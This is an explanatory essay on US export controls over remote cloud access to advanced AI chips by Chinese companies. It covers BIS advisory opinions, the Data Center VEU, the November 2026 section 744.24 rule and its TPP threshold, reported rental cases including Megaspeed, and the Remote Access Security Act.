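Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that pass from one place or person to another. A customer who runs a program on a remote server receives no hardware and may never download any software. BIS therefore did not treat renting out computing power as an export.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes how BIS built on this in three advisory opinions. In 2009, BIS decided that a cloud company was not the exporter when a customer created controlled technology on the company's machines and then downloaded it. In 2011, it concluded that the company also needed no license for foreign IT staff who had access to controlled data on its network. In 2014, it decided that letting people use a program online was not an export of the program, as long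 as they did not download it. This was practical for ordinary business software, because otherwise every foreign login to an accounting program might have raised a licensing question.

BIS wrote each opinion about one company's facts, and none concerned training large AI models. But the opinions had a large effect after BIS began restricting AI chips in October 2022. Although a supplier needed a license to ship an H100 to Shenzhen, a company there could generally still rent one in Malaysia or California.

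The access conditions of the Data Center VEU would have bound only the operators that agreed to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the same method in ordinary licenses. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and must list any intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that the screening particularly targets organizations on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries.

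### Chinese companies in other countries' data centers

Journalists have described several large rentals, which were not necessarily illegal at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, which would be 2,400 chips at eight per server. It had first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore, then set up a Malaysian company with local directors when checks on buyers in Singapore became stricter.

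That November, the same newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta. The customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was using much of the capacity of Datasection, a Japanese operator with about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka.

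The Data Center VEU was not available in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, so even a perfect committee would have had no authority over these three rentals. They are also only the cases that reporters found. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that when BIS announced its new rule, it gave no figure for the amount of computing involved.

A Chinese company can also own chips abroad through a subsidiary, and BIS treats this differently from renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May that suppliers have needed a license since November 2023 to send advanced chips to such a subsidiary in any country. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), companies had become unsure because the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement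 to another section of the regulations, and BIS then stopped enforcing that rule.

According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere obtained chips during this period. Tech Times also cites a Bloomberg report that officials disagreed about whether their own policy had opened a gap. A company that rented chips could avoid this legal question because the supplier sold the chips to the data center's owner.

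### What is known about Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the 50,000 disputed chips, raises questions about both rental and smuggling, which public discussion often confuses. The company may have broken no export rule if it let Chinese customers use chips in Malaysia before 19 November 2026, but it did break the rules if it sent the chips to China without a license.

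AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) dates its founding to 2023, probably meaning the cloud business. Nvidia approved the company within four days and later sold it more chips than to any other customer in Southeast Asia. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites financial statements showing that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets by the end of 2024.

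In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Justice had taken the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. No charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that police went to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in early 2026 because the FBI wanted to trace Nvidia chips. They found racks but no chips, which suggests that Megaspeed never installed the chips there but does not indicate where they went.

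The allegations about Chinese users are harder to assess. Alibaba's reported loan to Megaspeed gave it a financial interest in the company, and a reviewer would have asked what Alibaba expected in return, but a lender does not necessarily use the borrower's servers. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed's founder. That report concerns chips inside China rather than remote access, and the link to the founder does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

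Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A good census could show where the chips are now, but the lawyers would also need contracts, bills and login records going back to 2023 to find out who used them.

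### What a cloud company can learn about its customers

Suppose Khor Cloud has promised to limit what it rents to Chinese companies. A startup in Singapore asks for 1,000 H100s for six months.

Khor Cloud can establish the startup's identity fairly easily. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the startup would pay $48,000 a day. A sensible company wouldn't extend that much credit to a stranger, so Khor Cloud would look at the registration papers, meet the directors and check which bank account the money comes from. Latham & Watkins also suggests screening users by location and IP address. That catches careless users, but anyone can hide their location by routing their connection through another country.

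The privacy objection to identity checks is strongest for small accounts. A student who wants one chip for an afternoon has good reason not to upload a passport. Khor Cloud could exempt such accounts at little risk, as long as it looked for groups of small accounts that shared a payment card or worked on the same job.

Ownership is much harder to check. The startup's shareholder may be a holding company in a place that does not publish the names of owners. Khor Cloud can ask the startup for a signed statement naming its ultimate parent, and a false statement would at least provide evidence of deceit later. But the Chinese company in the Malaysian case reportedly had a local firm with local directors, which would have satisfied a basic check. Honest startups may object to disclosing their owners, because investors often keep their stakes private and a list of them could help a competitor.

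Even accurate ownership records may not show whether a customer should count as a Chinese company. The Shenzhen company's 30 percent stake might give it enough influence over the Dubai software firm to get access to the firm's rented chips. A Chinese founder could also move a company's headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its engineers in China. Khor Cloud would have to decide whether its promise covered these customers.

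Resellers create a further difficulty. The startup may plan to sublet its 1,000 chips to its own customers, and one of them may sublet its share again. Khor Cloud could ban subletting, but it would lose legitimate business because many software companies build their products on rented computing power. It could instead require the startup to screen its customers and hand over their names, but the startup would probably refuse, since Khor Cloud could then approach those customers directly. It would be better for the startup to give the names to an independent auditor or to BIS.

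Finally, Khor Cloud can monitor how the startup uses the chips. Without reading the startup's data, it can measure how many chips are busy, how much electricity they draw and how much traffic passes between servers. Training a large model usually keeps many chips working together for weeks, while the load from answering users' questions rises and falls with demand. Khor Cloud might be able to tell from these patterns that the startup was training a large model, but not what the model was or who wanted it.

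To learn more, Khor Cloud would have to inspect the customer's code or data. A hospital could hardly allow that, and a bank would worry about exposing its clients and its trading methods. Some customers encrypt their work so that the operator cannot read it. Routine inspection would drive away customers with good reasons for secrecy, and a dishonest customer could still disguise a training run as several smaller jobs.

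Khor Cloud already has to measure how much computing power each account uses to bill for it, so it can easily apply a numerical cap once it knows who is behind the account. Government vetting could help most with identifying that customer, because US officials may have intelligence about a front company that Khor Cloud could never obtain. The Data Center VEU would have given those officials customer names every six months to check against their intelligence. But customers might not want an American agency to know how much computing power they buy, and some countries' privacy laws could restrict what an operator may send.

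### The control of November 2026

BIS's new section 744.24 applies to data centers outside the United States whether or not anyone has vetted them. It requires a license for the chips that go into the data center, but not for a Chinese customer to log in.

A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", when it ships, that the data center will exceed 12,000,000 TPP for customers from Macau and D:5 countries. BIS counts indirect access, so renting through a reseller doesn't avoid the rule. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from willful avoidance of the facts. A supplier that hears Khor Cloud has a big Chinese customer therefore can't protect itself by not asking more.

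The threshold applies to all such customers combined. If Khor Cloud rented 500 H100s to one Chinese developer and 300 to another, the total would be about 12.6 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither customer would exceed it alone. As worded, the requirement would then cover any controlled AI chips for that data center, including chips for a hospital in Abu Dhabi.

The total can also cover several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Khor Cloud has one allowance if it runs Abu Dhabi and Fujairah as one system, but appears to have two if it keeps them separate. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which could make compliance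 easier but could also keep each site's total below the threshold.

BIS tried to stop a supplier and a data center from waiting until after delivery to add the Chinese customer. The EAR treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays in its rack. If Khor Cloud's Chinese business grows past the threshold a year after delivery, Khor Cloud may need a license. A company may need one even if it had no part in the original sale.

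A foreign-made product can normally fall outside the EAR if its controlled US components make up a small enough share of its value. The rule also prevents a company that knows of the prohibited use from relying on this exemption for a server with a covered American chip.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social media users. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares ordinary consumer businesses, but a data center has trouble verifying whether a customer's use qualifies. A Chinese social media company may use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model, and can switch between the two without telling the data center.

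Data centers that already exceeded the threshold before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS warned that those without one would "face future export restrictions", so it seems to rely mainly on their need for more chips to make them comply. That threat may be weak for a data center that already has all the chips it needs.

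Officials review license applications case by case, so they could allow a large rental to a Chinese bank and refuse one to a company with military customers. This review policy is more lenient than BIS's policy for shipping the most advanced chips to China, which is still a presumption of denial.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The number of chips that reach the threshold depends on the model.

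| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Fewest chips that exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

The GB300 figure is the chip's speed on 4-bit numbers, about 15,000 trillion operations per second, multiplied by four. Nvidia builds these chips into racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would cross the threshold when it rented a third rack. An operator could rent a customer many more older chips before reaching the threshold. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have been at roughly three times the threshold if they contained H100s, and just under it if they contained A100s.

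A customer can do serious work with 760 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 760 chips would need about five months for the final training run, excluding earlier experiments. A model that took 10^26 operations would need more than ten years on the same chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The threshold is low enough to prevent one site from training the largest models for Chinese companies, but it still allows them to train smaller models and do research.

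A company could also spread its work over several operators. If it rented 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, it would have 7,500 chips and no site would exceed the limit. It would struggle to train one large model across all ten because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could run trained models or separate experiments without much trouble. BIS might argue that the customer's own network had linked the sites, but each operator would see only its own share of the work.

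TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese university that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed it, but a company that rented 750 for three years would not.

### A general rule compared with promises from vetted sites

The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Data Center VEU conditions | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Approved applicants in countries where chips needed a license | Any outside the United States that use covered chips |
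| Limit on Chinese customers | Set privately for each operator | Public, and the same for all sites |
| Evidence available to BIS | Customer lists every six months, usage descriptions, visits by consent | Mainly due diligence records, investigations and license applications |
| Cost | High for each applicant, and none for others | Customer checks by suppliers and data centers worldwide |
| Main incentive to comply | Keeping the approval | Keeping the supply of chips, and avoiding penalties |

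The general rule's biggest advantage is that it leaves a refused customer with fewer alternatives. If only Khor Cloud had a limit, a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a nearby provider, and vetting would not have reduced the developer's computing power. Section 744.24 also applies to that provider, and to providers in Osaka and Jakarta. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule will bring significantly more scrutiny to sales to third-party data centers.

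However, BIS would know less about each data center under Section 744.24. Under the Data Center VEU, an official could look up Khor Cloud's customers in its July report. Section 744.24 relies heavily on suppliers and data centers to discover Chinese owners and decide whether a license is needed. BIS may first hear of a large rental from a competitor's complaint or a newspaper report. Its officers would then have to obtain the records, often from another country, and prove what the supplier knew.

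Suppliers and data centers also have mixed motives. They could face penalties for ignoring obvious signs, but a supplier that investigates thoroughly may lose a valuable order. Operators under the VEU program had the same conflict, since they would have reported on customers that paid them. Still, an approved operator would have had to report in writing twice a year, and falsifying that report would have been riskier than failing to ask a customer an awkward question.

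The costs are harder to compare. Applying for the Data Center VEU was expensive, but BIS expected only ten applications. Section 744.24 could lead thousands of companies to check their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with China. The check should be quick for a small cloud company with 200 H100s, because it could rent out all of them and stay below the threshold unless its site was linked to others.

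BIS could combine the two by requiring large data centers to report their biggest customers and those customers' ultimate parents. Officials would get most of the useful information in the VEU reports without a FedRAMP assessment or approval for each building. Large operators would still dislike disclosing their customers, but because all of them would have to, none would lose business to a competitor that had stayed out of the program.

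### Did earlier law already restrict rentals?

Supporters of the new control argue that blocking chip shipments to China makes little sense if Chinese companies can still use the chips remotely from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is worried about what those companies could produce with the chips, such as a model that could help develop weapons or run cyberattacks, and that concern applies wherever the chips are located. BIS also described the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

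The comparison is persuasive for training large models, but renting chips is not quite equivalent to owning them. A foreign data center can cut off a customer overnight, and the US government can pressure the data center's owner, but nobody can cut off a Chinese company this way from chips it owns in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips may also buy more domestic ones, which would help China's chip industry and reduce American suppliers' sales. But as long as Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough competitive chips, each large rental that BIS prevents probably reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers.

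In the preamble to the rule, BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS based this on the November 2023 license requirement for chips destined for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data center deployments with remote Chinese customers "significant but contestable". BIS could try to penalize suppliers and operators with large Chinese customers before November 2026 if those arrangements already needed a license.

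One could defend BIS's reading by considering whom a chip is meant for. If a Malaysian company buys a hall full of servers solely because a Chinese customer has agreed to rent all of them for five years, the supplier arguably sent them for the Chinese customer. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud company that buys chips before finding customers for them.

The evidence that the law did not already require a license is stronger. BIS had said for years that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* treats the November rule as narrowing that position without abandoning it. In 2024, BIS planned to set thresholds for what approved data centers could provide to entities of concern. It would have been odd to negotiate these if the law already required a license. BIS also gave existing services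 90 days to apply. Officials can reply that the old opinions concerned particular facts, as Latham & Watkins acknowledge, but companies had few other official statements to rely on.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress who wanted to restrict rentals generally assumed that BIS lacked the power to do so. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, said people could train AI models remotely on advanced American chips and that BIS had "no authority to require a license". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, argued the bill would make clear that export control law covers cloud computing "just like physical chips". Their statements make it harder for BIS to argue that everyone understood the earlier law to restrict such rentals.

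The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself. According to Latham & Watkins, it covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would cover purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access. Negligence is a lower bar than the knowledge test in section 744.24, and BIS could apply it to a user who failed to take reasonable care.

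The bill would also apply to data centers inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a chip that an American cloud company buys and keeps in Texas. A Chinese developer could still rent 5,000 such chips. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for that rental, but it would first have to write regulations choosing the items, users and thresholds.

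The main objection to the bill is its breadth. The authority would cover nearly anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary engineering software, and a cautious company might have to review foreign users of products that have little to do with AI. The Senate version cites narrower concerns, such as training models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. BIS could also regulate only AI chips, though a later administration could reverse that decision.

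The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A companion bill from McCormick and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had gone to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025. Both bills were still in that committee on 20 March 2026. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill a third time.
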